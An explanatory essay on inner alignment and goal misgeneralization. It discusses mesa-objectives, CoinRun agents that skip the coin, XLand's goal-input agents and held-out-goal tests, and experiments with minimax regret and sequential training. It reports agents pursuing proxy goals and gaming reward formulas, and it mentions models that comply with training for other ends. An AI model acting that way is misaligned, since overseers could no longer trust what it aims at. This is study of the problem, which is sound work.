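# Goals given as input and goals learned in training: what XLand's held-out-goal tests show

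## What inner alignment asks, and why varied training goals looked like a test of it

Inner alignment is the question of whether the aim a trained AI system has learned matches the objective its developers trained it on. The question arises because developers don't write the system's behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the system scores well. A high score shows that the system does the right things in training situations. It doesn't show what the system is aiming at, so it doesn't establish what the system will do in other situations.

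Much of the experimental work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains agents. An agent is a program that acts in an environment such as a video game. It receives a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the trained function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. After training, the policy runs by itself, and reward no longer affects it unless the agent observes the reward.

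A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it leads to something else. It can be impossible to tell from an agent's behavior which kind of goal it is pursuing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If training rewards lamplight, an agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses behave identically, since both press as often as they can. Pressing is instrumental for the first agent and terminal for the second. The reward comes with the light, ten seconds after the press, so its timing does in principle show which goal is being rewarded. But training selects agents by their outputs, which are the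 same for both agents here.

### Aims that training never scores

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment using a narrow notion of a goal. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The training algorithm is an optimizer, and its objective, the base objective, is whatever the developers chose to measure, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. The trained network may also be an optimizer, with its own objective, the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

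On the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy for its own objective, they write the relation as follows:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. Training selects θ by how well that policy scores on O_base, while the network selects the policy using O_mesa. Training never evaluates O_mesa directly, so any mesa-objective whose best policy also does well on the training data can persist.

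A proxy goal is one that earns reward in training only because it coincides with the intended goal. In the 2019 illustration, every door in the training maze is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" bring the same reward. When the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the two goals require reaching different objects.

If the agent then heads competently for the red objects, it shows goal misgeneralization, which means that it stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, where the policy acts incompetently outside its training conditions. The difference matters in practice because a better model of the environment would normally fix incompetence, but it would help an agent that plans towards the wrong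 goal to reach that goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, if need be after a little further tuning. Otherwise the failure counts as one of capability. The paper defines goals by behaviour alone. An agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or has a "desire" to pursue it. This makes goal misgeneralization much easier to test for than a mismatched mesa-objective. However, a positive result shows only which description fits the agent's behaviour. Saying that the agent has a terminal goal is a further claim about what produces that behaviour.

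### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle new levels. A program generates the levels. Each has the agent starting at the far left, a single coin at the far right, and obstacles in between, some of which move. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent. The only reward comes from taking the coin, and a level ends when the agent takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

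Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the end of the level. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random but reachable spot. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, and otherwise it carried on to the end of the level. The researchers knew of no earlier empirical demonstration of such a failure. They first called it an "objective robustness" failure and adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" in a later version of the paper.

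The agent received reward only for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, so outer alignment is not the issue here.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a crude baseline policy that cycles at random through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from dodging monsters and not getting stuck, and in one recorded episode it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary algorithm as the solution, so a poor result for the ordinary agent helped its case. Still, the behaviour matches what Koch and colleagues saw, although the two groups scored their agents differently and their rates are not comparable.

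The agent's policy, the part that picks actions, had learned to move right, while its critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the policy went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which the agent got that far. It was therefore natural, but slightly wrong, to say that the agent was aiming for the end of the level instead of the coin. Even in a toy game, the aim that onlookers infer from an agent's behaviour may need correcting when someone changes the test.

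During training the coin and the end of the level were in the same place, so no learner could have known which of them the reward was for, and one could argue that the agent made no mistake. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect better, but they say this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, because realistic tasks are full of features that reliably accompany success in training and may stop doing so afterwards. When the training data fit more than one goal, which one the agent learns depends on the learning method's own tendencies, called its inductive biases. They suspect that the agent learned to "go right" in CoinRun because it is such a simple rule of action.

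A proxy can also start out as a way to reach the intended goal. In another of their games, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests brings reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key makes sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It treated an instrumental goal as if it were a terminal one.

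### Moving the coin during training

If ambiguity causes the failure, training levels that remove the ambiguity should reduce it. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end, separately from how often it died or got stuck. Their results appear as a plot without exact percentages, but agents skipped the coin less often as the share of randomized levels rose. Most of the improvement came between 0 and 2 percent, where the failure rate fell to roughly a third of its initial value. Agents also died or got stuck more often, so some of the improvement in aim came with a loss of competence.

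Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent that just heads right picks up a randomly placed coin about 59 percent of the time. If that rate holds here, such an agent would miss the reward in at most about 0.8 percent of its training levels when 2 percent of them have randomly placed coins (0.02 × 0.41). This figure is rough because it combines two experiments, but it suggests that missing the reward in fewer than one training level in a hundred was enough to change what most of these agents did at test time.

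The variation doesn't have to cover every case either. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level. In the randomly selected clips they posted as *coinrun videos*, this agent goes for the coin wherever it is, while an agent trained with the coin only at the end runs past it until time is up.

### From one coin to a space of goals

These results suggest that if moving the coin during training can rule out one proxy goal, varying worlds and goals on a vast scale might rule out all of them. Hubinger and colleagues had already sketched this idea in 2019 as a form of adversarial training, using a very wide range of environments chosen to expose wrong objectives. For it to work, they wrote, there must be some situation for every rival objective that training could reach more easily than the intended one, in which the two call for different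 behavior and the agent has an incentive to pursue the intended one.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose training reaches an objective more easily the fewer bits it takes to describe. There are 2ⁿ − 1 binary descriptions shorter than n bits, so each extra bit in the intended objective roughly doubles the number of possible rivals. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that ruling them all out gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complex. But one well-chosen situation can eliminate many rivals at once. For example, putting a coin in the middle of a level counts against "go right", "touch the end wall" and any other objective that leads the agent past the coin.

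Variety may also create proxies. Hubinger and colleagues note that a more complex environment offers more candidate proxies, and that an agent in it saves more computation by pursuing one instead of working out afresh what serves the real objective. A richer training world could therefore make proxy goals either less or more likely, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

Later experiments support varied training, provided the variety is of the right kind. In a small grid world that Shah and colleagues built, agents earn reward by collecting apples, and shields are useful only while monsters are present. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free stretches, fixed this. The short episodes had contained enough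 information to tell the two aims apart, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but preferring shields reduced the agent's reward too little for that to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a related problem in cheese-finding mazes. Under every training method and mix of levels, agents earned high returns on levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree. Only levels where the two disagree revealed which agents had gone wrong, and on those levels the agents were still competent enough to pursue a proxy that had never been part of the reward. According to Shah and colleagues, the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation before an agent is deployed.

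XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, looks like an answer to that difficulty because it generates a huge number of tasks and varies the goals along with the worlds. If one task rewards an agent for holding a ball and the next rewards it for keeping away from the ball, an agent that always seeks the ball won't earn reward in both. DeepMind also kept some goals out of training and used them only for testing. An agent that succeeds on these held-out goals has evidently not learned a single crude proxy such as "go right".

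But the two experiments differ in a way that more variety does not remove. The CoinRun agent was never told its goal and had to acquire whatever aim it had from reward, whereas the XLand agent observes a goal input that specifies the condition for reward in the current task. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two ways that information about an objective can enter a system. Training can build it into what the system aims at, or it can arrive through the system's input, in which case the system may represent the objective correctly and act on it without having made it its own. They had in mind a system that works out what its trainers are scoring and complies for the sake of some other end, but an XLand agent need not be that elaborate for the distinction to apply. When it reaches a goal it has never met before, it has shown that it can read a goal and carry it out. The open question is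 whether that success is also evidence about what training has instilled in it as a terminal goal, or shows only that the agent can follow a goal it is given.

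## How XLand tells the agent its goal and tests it on new ones

XLand is a space of games set in small three-dimensional worlds with simulated physics. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define a task in it as a combination of a world, one goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players:

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

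The world w is the starting state of an episode. It fixes the layout of floors and ramps, the positions of objects and players, and the gadget each player carries. A gadget either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or player back to its starting point. The goals g₁ to gₙ make up the game. The agent under study is player 1, and the policies π₂ to πₙ control its co-players. A co-player can be a previously trained agent or a trivial policy that stands still or acts at random. Every episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes in real time.

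A program generates worlds and games separately, so the same world can host many different games.

### Goals as logical formulas

Goals are built from atomic predicates, which are statements about the current state that are either true (1) or false (0). These predicates use four relations. "Near" means within one metre, "on" means touching the upper surface of a floor, "see" means, for a player, having something in its field of view, and "hold" means gripping an object with a beam. The relations apply to nine coloured objects, the coloured floors, the player itself and its opponent. This gives 212 atomic predicates, and a goal can also use the negation of any of them.

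A goal lists one or more options, and each option lists predicates that must all be true at once. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands", and it can express any true-or-false combination of the predicates. If φᵢⱼ is predicate j of option i, the goal and its reward in state s are:

g = ⋁ᵢ ⋀ⱼ φᵢⱼ

r_g(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only if all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option has all its predicates true. The whole formula is the task's reward predicate, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every time step when it holds.

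One of the paper's examples uses four predicates:

- φ₁: the agent holds the purple sphere
- φ₂: the agent is near the yellow sphere
- φ₃: the agent sees the opponent
- φ₄: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

The goal is (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄). Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere while the opponent, in plain view, holds that sphere. Then φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 1, φ₃ = 1 and φ₄ = 0, so neither option is complete:

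r = max[min(0, 1), min(1, 1, 0)] = max[0, 0] = 0

If the opponent lets go and the sphere stays within a metre of the agent, φ₄ becomes 1:

r = max[min(0, 1), min(1, 1, 1)] = max[0, 1] = 1

The agent now earns 1 per step for as long as this lasts, although it did nothing to cause it. If it looks away from the opponent, the reward drops to 0, unless by then it has picked up the purple sphere, which completes the other option.

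Training maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted slightly. The best policy therefore makes the formula true early and keeps it true. The formula covers only the current state, so the reward doesn't depend on how the agent got there. In a hand-written task called Stop Rolling, the agent earns reward while a purple sphere on a slope is neither touching the bottom floor nor held by the agent. One version of the agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward during each brief fall. A later version threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode. Both behaviours satisfy the formula as written, but blocking the sphere satisfies it for more steps.

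Each goal in the evaluation games has at most three options, and each option has at most three predicates. Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 atomic predicates still give more than 10¹⁸ different goals of the largest size, if a player can satisfy each predicate independently of the others.

### What the agent observes

At each time step the policy receives a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels from the player's viewpoint, its previous action, and readings about its own body (proprioception). These readings cover its acceleration, whether it is holding something, and the distance of the held object and the force on it. The rest of the observation is the goal input.

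The goal input is a pair of number tables. One records which predicates each option requires to be true, which it requires to be false and which it ignores. The other identifies each predicate by five codes, one for the relation and four for the colours and shapes of the two things it relates. The agent doesn't have to interpret English sentences, although DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary for general readers, describes the goal input as text. Every goal uses the same codes, so a goal that is new to the agent still consists of parts it has met in other combinations.

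The agent observes neither its co-players' goals nor its own reward. It has to work out from the image whether its goal is met. In one test, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube each near a purple cube, but not near each other. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them several times. After about 50 seconds it happened on an arrangement that worked, looked again and stopped moving the cubes, without receiving any reward signal. Stooke and colleagues also report that the network's internal activity differs between rewarding states and others.

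The network doesn't receive reward as an input, with one exception during training. Like the CoinRun agent, the XLand agent has a critic, and training uses the critic's value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. This estimate receives the reward from the previous time step, because the team found that this made learning faster. The network also contains internal value estimates that influence the agent's actions, and these never receive the reward. An additional training loss pulls the two kinds of estimate towards each other. The critic's estimate isn't used after training, so a test agent can't use reward to find out whether it is doing the right thing.

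### How the goal enters the network

The goal enters the policy network at a late stage. An image-processing network first compresses the pixels. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, then combines the result with the proprioceptive readings to produce an internal state hₜ. The goal is not an input to this memory, but it still affects the memory indirectly, because it influences where the agent goes and therefore what it sees.

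A small classifier, the predicate predictor, takes hₜ and the codes of the predicates in the current goal, and estimates which of them are currently true. It is trained with an auxiliary loss, a training target in addition to reward, that compares its estimates with the true values from the simulator. This gives the network much more detailed feedback than reward does. A reward of 0 indicates only that no option is complete, whereas the auxiliary loss gives separate feedback on whether the sphere is near the pyramid and whether the opponent is in view. So the agent didn't rely on reward alone to learn what its goal codes refer to.

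A separate network turns each predicate in the goal into a list of numbers, combines the predicates within each option, and then combines the options into a goal embedding. This embedding goes to the goal attention module, which Stooke and colleagues call GOAT. Attention lets a network select information. The module uses the goal embedding and the predicted truth values as a query to select the relevant information from hₜ.

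GOAT does this once for the full goal and once for each option as if that option were the entire goal. For each of these it produces a goal-specific state ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾ and a value estimate v̂⁽ⁱ⁾, with i = 0 for the full goal. The estimate for an option predicts how much reward the agent would collect by concentrating on that option until the end of the episode. GOAT then mixes the states, giving more weight to those with higher values:

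αᵢ = exp(v̂⁽ⁱ⁾ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(v̂⁽ʲ⁾ / 0.1)

With the divisor of 0.1, a state whose value estimate is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times as much weight (e²). The last part of the network turns the mixture into a probability for each possible action.

An agent that plays perfectly can't earn less with the goal "A or B" than with A alone, since it can always ignore B. The value of the full goal should therefore be at least as high as the value of its best option, and additional training losses push the agent's value estimates toward meeting this condition. After training, the estimates met it about 90 percent of the time for goals with more than one option.

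In one test episode, the agent's goal had three options. One was to get a black pyramid onto an orange floor, and another was to get the same pyramid near a yellow sphere. The agent could see the pyramid and the floor from the start, and it initially valued the floor option highest. About two and a half seconds in, the yellow sphere came into view, the value estimate for the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead. Stooke and colleagues write that this hints at intentional decisions between options. But the network has a separate channel for each option and a rule that favours the one with the highest value, so its designers had already built in much of what the agent needed to switch.

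Keeping the goal out of the memory also lets GOAT evaluate several options at each time step without running a separate memory for each one. According to Stooke and colleagues, this is arguably also why the agent can cope when the experimenters change its goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training.

Agents can still learn to follow the goal input without GOAT. In a comparison modelled on the project's third round of training, replacing GOAT with a simpler network reduced performance on the agent's weaker games by about 30 percent. Removing the procedure that selects suitable training tasks as well reduced it by about 65 percent.

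### Five generations of training

That procedure, dynamic task generation, filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, as most randomly generated tasks are. Before an agent trains on a proposed task, the agent and a policy that acts at random each play ten trial episodes of it. The task goes into training if the agent doesn't already score well on it too often, the agent reliably does better than the random policy, and the random policy does badly. The thresholds for these tests differ between agents. A population of agents trains in parallel, and the system occasionally replaces a worse agent with a copy of a better one, slightly altering the copied thresholds.

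The team trained five such populations, or generations, in sequence. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players. DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, encountering 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion training steps.

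The first two generations trained on a different reward, called self reward-play:

rₜˢʳᵖ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Self reward-play gives a reward of 1 whenever the goal changes from unmet to met or from met to unmet, so an agent gets the most reward by repeatedly achieving the goal and undoing it. This was meant to encourage exploration. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't observe its reward takes a risk whenever it moves something, because it may be undoing a state that was already rewarded. Self reward-play removes that reason to leave things alone.

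It also shows that the goal input alone doesn't determine what an agent does with it. Training in the first two generations favoured agents that switched the given condition on and off, while training in the last three favoured agents that kept it true. The researchers made this change through the reward and the discounting of later rewards. The third generation learned from a teacher that still switched the condition on and off, but the imitation loss applied only at steps that followed an unrewarded state. The students therefore copied how the teacher reached a goal and had no incentive to copy how it undid one.

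### Which games stayed out of training

The evaluation tasks came from the same kind of generator as the training tasks. Stooke and colleagues first created a test set, then a validation set that excluded all games and worlds within a certain distance of the test set. According to the paper's appendix, they made a list of unique games, counting two games as the same if they differed only by a consistent swap of object colours, and divided it between the two sets. During training, the generator rejected any game that matched one on the list under this rule, so a test game about yellow spheres couldn't appear in training with purple ones. It did the same for worlds.

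The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. No agent trained on the 2,900 pairs in the validation set, but the system used agents' scores on them to decide which agents to copy. The test set did not affect this selection.

This procedure holds out whole games, which are combinations of goals, so an individual goal in a held-out game may have appeared in training. For example, hide and seek never occurred in training, but Stooke and colleagues note that agents did train on games in which their own goal was to see the other player and the other player had a different goal. The seeker's goal was therefore familiar when the agent first played hide and seek.

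Larger test goals were more likely to be new to the agent. Only a few hundred goals consist of a single predicate, so an agent that has played 700,000 games has very probably received many of them before. For these goals, the test mainly adds a new world and a new combination with another player's goal. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals of the largest size, so a test goal of that size is almost certainly new, and therefore held out in the full sense. The test set deliberately includes both simple and complex goals, with games spread evenly over different numbers of options and predicates. Familiar simple goals are unlikely to explain the good results, because the agent's scores relative to other agents tended to be higher on games with many predicates.

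### What the scores measure

Returns from different XLand tasks aren't directly comparable. An agent that starts next to the object it has to be near can collect almost 900, while even a perfect player may earn much less in a task with a long search and a strong opponent. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the agent's score on a goal by a reference score:

normalised score = agent's return / best return among the reference agents

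Both returns are averages over worlds, taken against the most difficult mixture of co-players. The best return can also come from a mixture of reference agents. The researchers find this mixture by computing a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They then rank the normalised scores from lowest to highest and report percentiles, so that excellent results on some games can't hide failures on others. They also measure participation, the share of tasks in which the agent gets any reward.

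| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

The final agent thus reached at least 82 percent of the reference score in roughly nine games out of ten, and at least 112 percent in half of them. Scores can exceed 100 percent because the reference for the test set comes from a fixed group of agents trained earlier, which the final agent beat. The percentages therefore don't show how close it came to perfect play. The table also shows that after two generations of self reward-play, the agent could reach a rewarding state in almost as many tasks as the final agent, but was much worse at collecting reward.

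Participation is a lenient measure because the agent needs only one rewarded step out of 900 to count as participating. In the 5 percent of tasks where the agent never scored, Stooke and colleagues found that humans could not achieve the goal either. Excluding these tasks raises participation to 100 percent. Nearly all of them required the agent to make the co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a simulation bug had put the object outside the playable area.

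The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. These include versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. Some involve situations the training generator would very rarely or never produce. The final agent's average return on the 42 tasks was 585. Since no agent can earn more than 900, that is at least 65 percent of the best possible result.

The agent scored in 36 of the 42 tasks. The paper abstract's claim that the agent earns reward in every evaluation level that humans can solve holds only for the automatically generated test set. In one of the failed tasks, the agent has to cross a gap to reach an object, but it falls in and can't get out. Training worlds never contained places an agent couldn't escape. In another, a co-player follows the agent, and the agent earns reward if it leads the co-player onto a certain floor. The agent never managed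 this at first, but it did so consistently after 100 million more training steps on that task, which took about 30 minutes. The task was therefore solvable, and the agent's goal input specified exactly what would earn reward. Before this extra training, the agent had not worked out how the co-player would respond, and it didn't experiment to find out.

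## What success on held-out goals rules out

An agent that pursued one fixed aim in every XLand task could not have earned the final agent's scores. The goal language contains the negation of every predicate, so some goals would reward the opposite of whatever such an agent tried to bring about. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a one-flag version of capture the flag. One player earns reward while a black cube is on the blue floor and off the red one, and the other while it is on the red floor and off the blue one. An agent that always aimed to get black cubes onto blue floors would do well as the first player but work against its given goal as the second.

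The percentile scores are much stronger evidence for this than participation. The evaluation games range evenly from fully cooperative to fully competitive, and they exclude goals that every state or no state would satisfy. To reach 82 percent of the reference score in nine games out of ten, an agent must behave differently for different goals. Since XLand generates worlds and games separately, the agent can infer little from a world's appearance about which behaviour will earn reward.

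Memorized pairs of goal and behaviour can't explain the scores either. The final agent played about 700,000 games, while Stooke and colleagues put the number of possible two-player games with goals of the largest size at more than 10³⁷. None of the test games appeared in training, so memorizing whole games would not help. The agent could still have learned one routine for each of the 212 predicates and a rule for combining them. That would be a real ability to compose goals, but it means the test measures how well the agent handles new combinations of familiar parts.

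Proxies based on a single layout, colour or shape fail for a similar reason. Worlds of nine by nine tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ floor plans, so a habit such as "go right" won't help an agent much. Every evaluation world also contains one object of each combination of colour and shape. If the goal concerns the yellow sphere, an agent that looked only for yellow or only for spheres would often pick the wrong object.

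Agents trained on a single object do pick up such proxies, and which one they pick up can depend on chance. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agent then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in simplified mazes with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem.

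The likely reason is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. In the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training. In the red channel, the green line is missing and only the gem remains. Agents with identical training apparently came to rely on different channels. On black backgrounds, they split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. That preference explained just over half of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so the channel explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

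### Shah's diversity model

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, discussed XLand in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 and gave a general account of such results, which he called "Diversity is all you need". On this account, a trained system can handle new values of a task feature F if and only if F varied in training. For example, F might be the colour of the pyramid that the agent has to reach. If the pyramid is yellow in every training task, the network can specialize in yellow pyramids. If the colour varies widely, specializing in one colour fails, so the network has to learn a computation that works for any colour. Shah adds that the account isn't literally true and describes only the main effect.

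XLand fits the model, since its goals and worlds varied and its agents coped with new goals of a similar type. Shah contrasts it with an earlier hide-and-seek project that kept the objective fixed, varied the world much less and got its diversity from fewer than ten emergent strategies. The hide-and-seek agents could not adapt to new tasks with a little further training. The XLand agent's failure to escape from a gap also fits the model, since its training worlds had no such traps.

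Shah made two predictions about XLand agents:

- They will fail on objectives that the training predicates can't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other".
- They will fail in any environment outside XLand, unless it looks very similar.

In his view, the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games, not for solving problems in general.

Shah's example for the first prediction is the goal "All the pyramids are near each other". An evaluation world contains three pyramids, one of each colour, so this goal is equivalent to three "near" predicates joined by "and", which fits within a single option of an ordinary XLand goal. As Shah points out, the agent has never encountered the word "all", so his example tests a new way of stating a goal. A goal that depends on the order of events, such as touching the sphere before the cube, would be a harder test, because no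 formula about the current state can express it.

XLand's own evaluation tests neither prediction, since even the 42 hand-written tasks use XLand's predicates and physics. The two later studies discussed below don't test the predictions either, because their agents have no goal input and never trained in XLand. They do test the idea behind the predictions, that variation in training determines what an agent can cope with, and they show that the amount and kind of variation matter.

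### When two aims call for different behaviour

Variation helps against a proxy only if it produces distinguishing cases, situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this into a definition. Let Vᴿ(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal R, and let R̃ be a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

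argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π Vᴿ(π; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing, so training there can't discourage that pursuit.

Suppose a fraction α of training levels is distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, this agent is acceptable whenever α ≤ ε. For example, it is acceptable if 1 percent of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2 percent. If a fraction β of the levels it meets after training is distinguishing, its average loss on the levels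 it meets then can exceed βC. This shows what can happen, but not which of the acceptable policies a real learner will find.

The alternative is to train against the worst case. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between its expected return and the best possible return there. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret and the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare. If an agent ignored the true goal, the adversary would pick levels where doing so causes high regret.

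The researchers tried this in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. The baseline was domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mixture.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization worked |
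|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Two of these shares are well above the 2 percent that made most of the difference in CoinRun. So it isn't enough for a feature to vary a little, and the amount needed depends on the task.

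The researchers compared the baseline with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Robust prioritized level replay stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. Each method used one of two regret estimates. The practical estimate treats the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible, and the idealized one calculates the true maximum.

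In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with the idealized estimate worked in all three environments at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. But with the practical estimate, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. High returns are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated how much more return the agent could have earned.

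When there were no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods had none to amplify. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed whether a level was distinguishing. A separate experiment allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, and ACCEL could then prevent misgeneralization even when it started with none. An adversary can make a rare kind of level common, but only if it is able to build levels of that kind.

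XLand's dynamic task generation also adapts training to the agent, but it accepts only tasks on which the agent already does reliably better than a random policy. Suppose an agent pursued a proxy and earned nothing on a task where the proxy and the rewarded goal call for different behavior. The system would discard that task, even though training on it could correct the agent. It would keep tasks on which the proxy earned a little reward. Selecting agents by validation score works against such proxies, because an agent that fails on many validation games is likely to be replaced by a copy of a better one. The filter hardly matters for crude proxies such as "always fetch the purple sphere", which conflict with the rewarded goal in most XLand tasks, but a proxy that fails only in rare tasks could survive more easily.

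### Preferences left over from earlier training

An agent that has learned its current task well may still retain preferences from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in eight-by-eight mazes. The agents saw only the image, with no separate goal input. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which produced 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

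The test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. Brown and Young used 24 objects, whose features included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, and ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. Training did not require sensible choices between such objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

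After training on one object, agents were generally drawn more to its shape than to its colour. After a second stage of training with a new goal, they still favoured colours and shapes that only their first goal had. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and agents learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the outcome for such pairs.

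Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more kinds of objects, as one would expect from Shah's model. But even agents trained on a single object still followed whichever familiar features were present when they met new objects. Variation in training affects how widely an agent applies what it has learned, but an agent trained without it can still have definite preferences.

Brown and Young also built a model to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. It describes an object by a list φ that marks its colour and shape, and gives it the value

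v(φ) = φ · Sw

The ten numbers in w change as the model simulates training. The matrix S is the same for all agents and captures how strongly each feature registers and how far training on one feature spills over to others. When only one object is present, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). If w starts at zero and training on a goal g runs to completion, the value of another object as a share of the goal's value is

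v(φ) / v(g) = (φ · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

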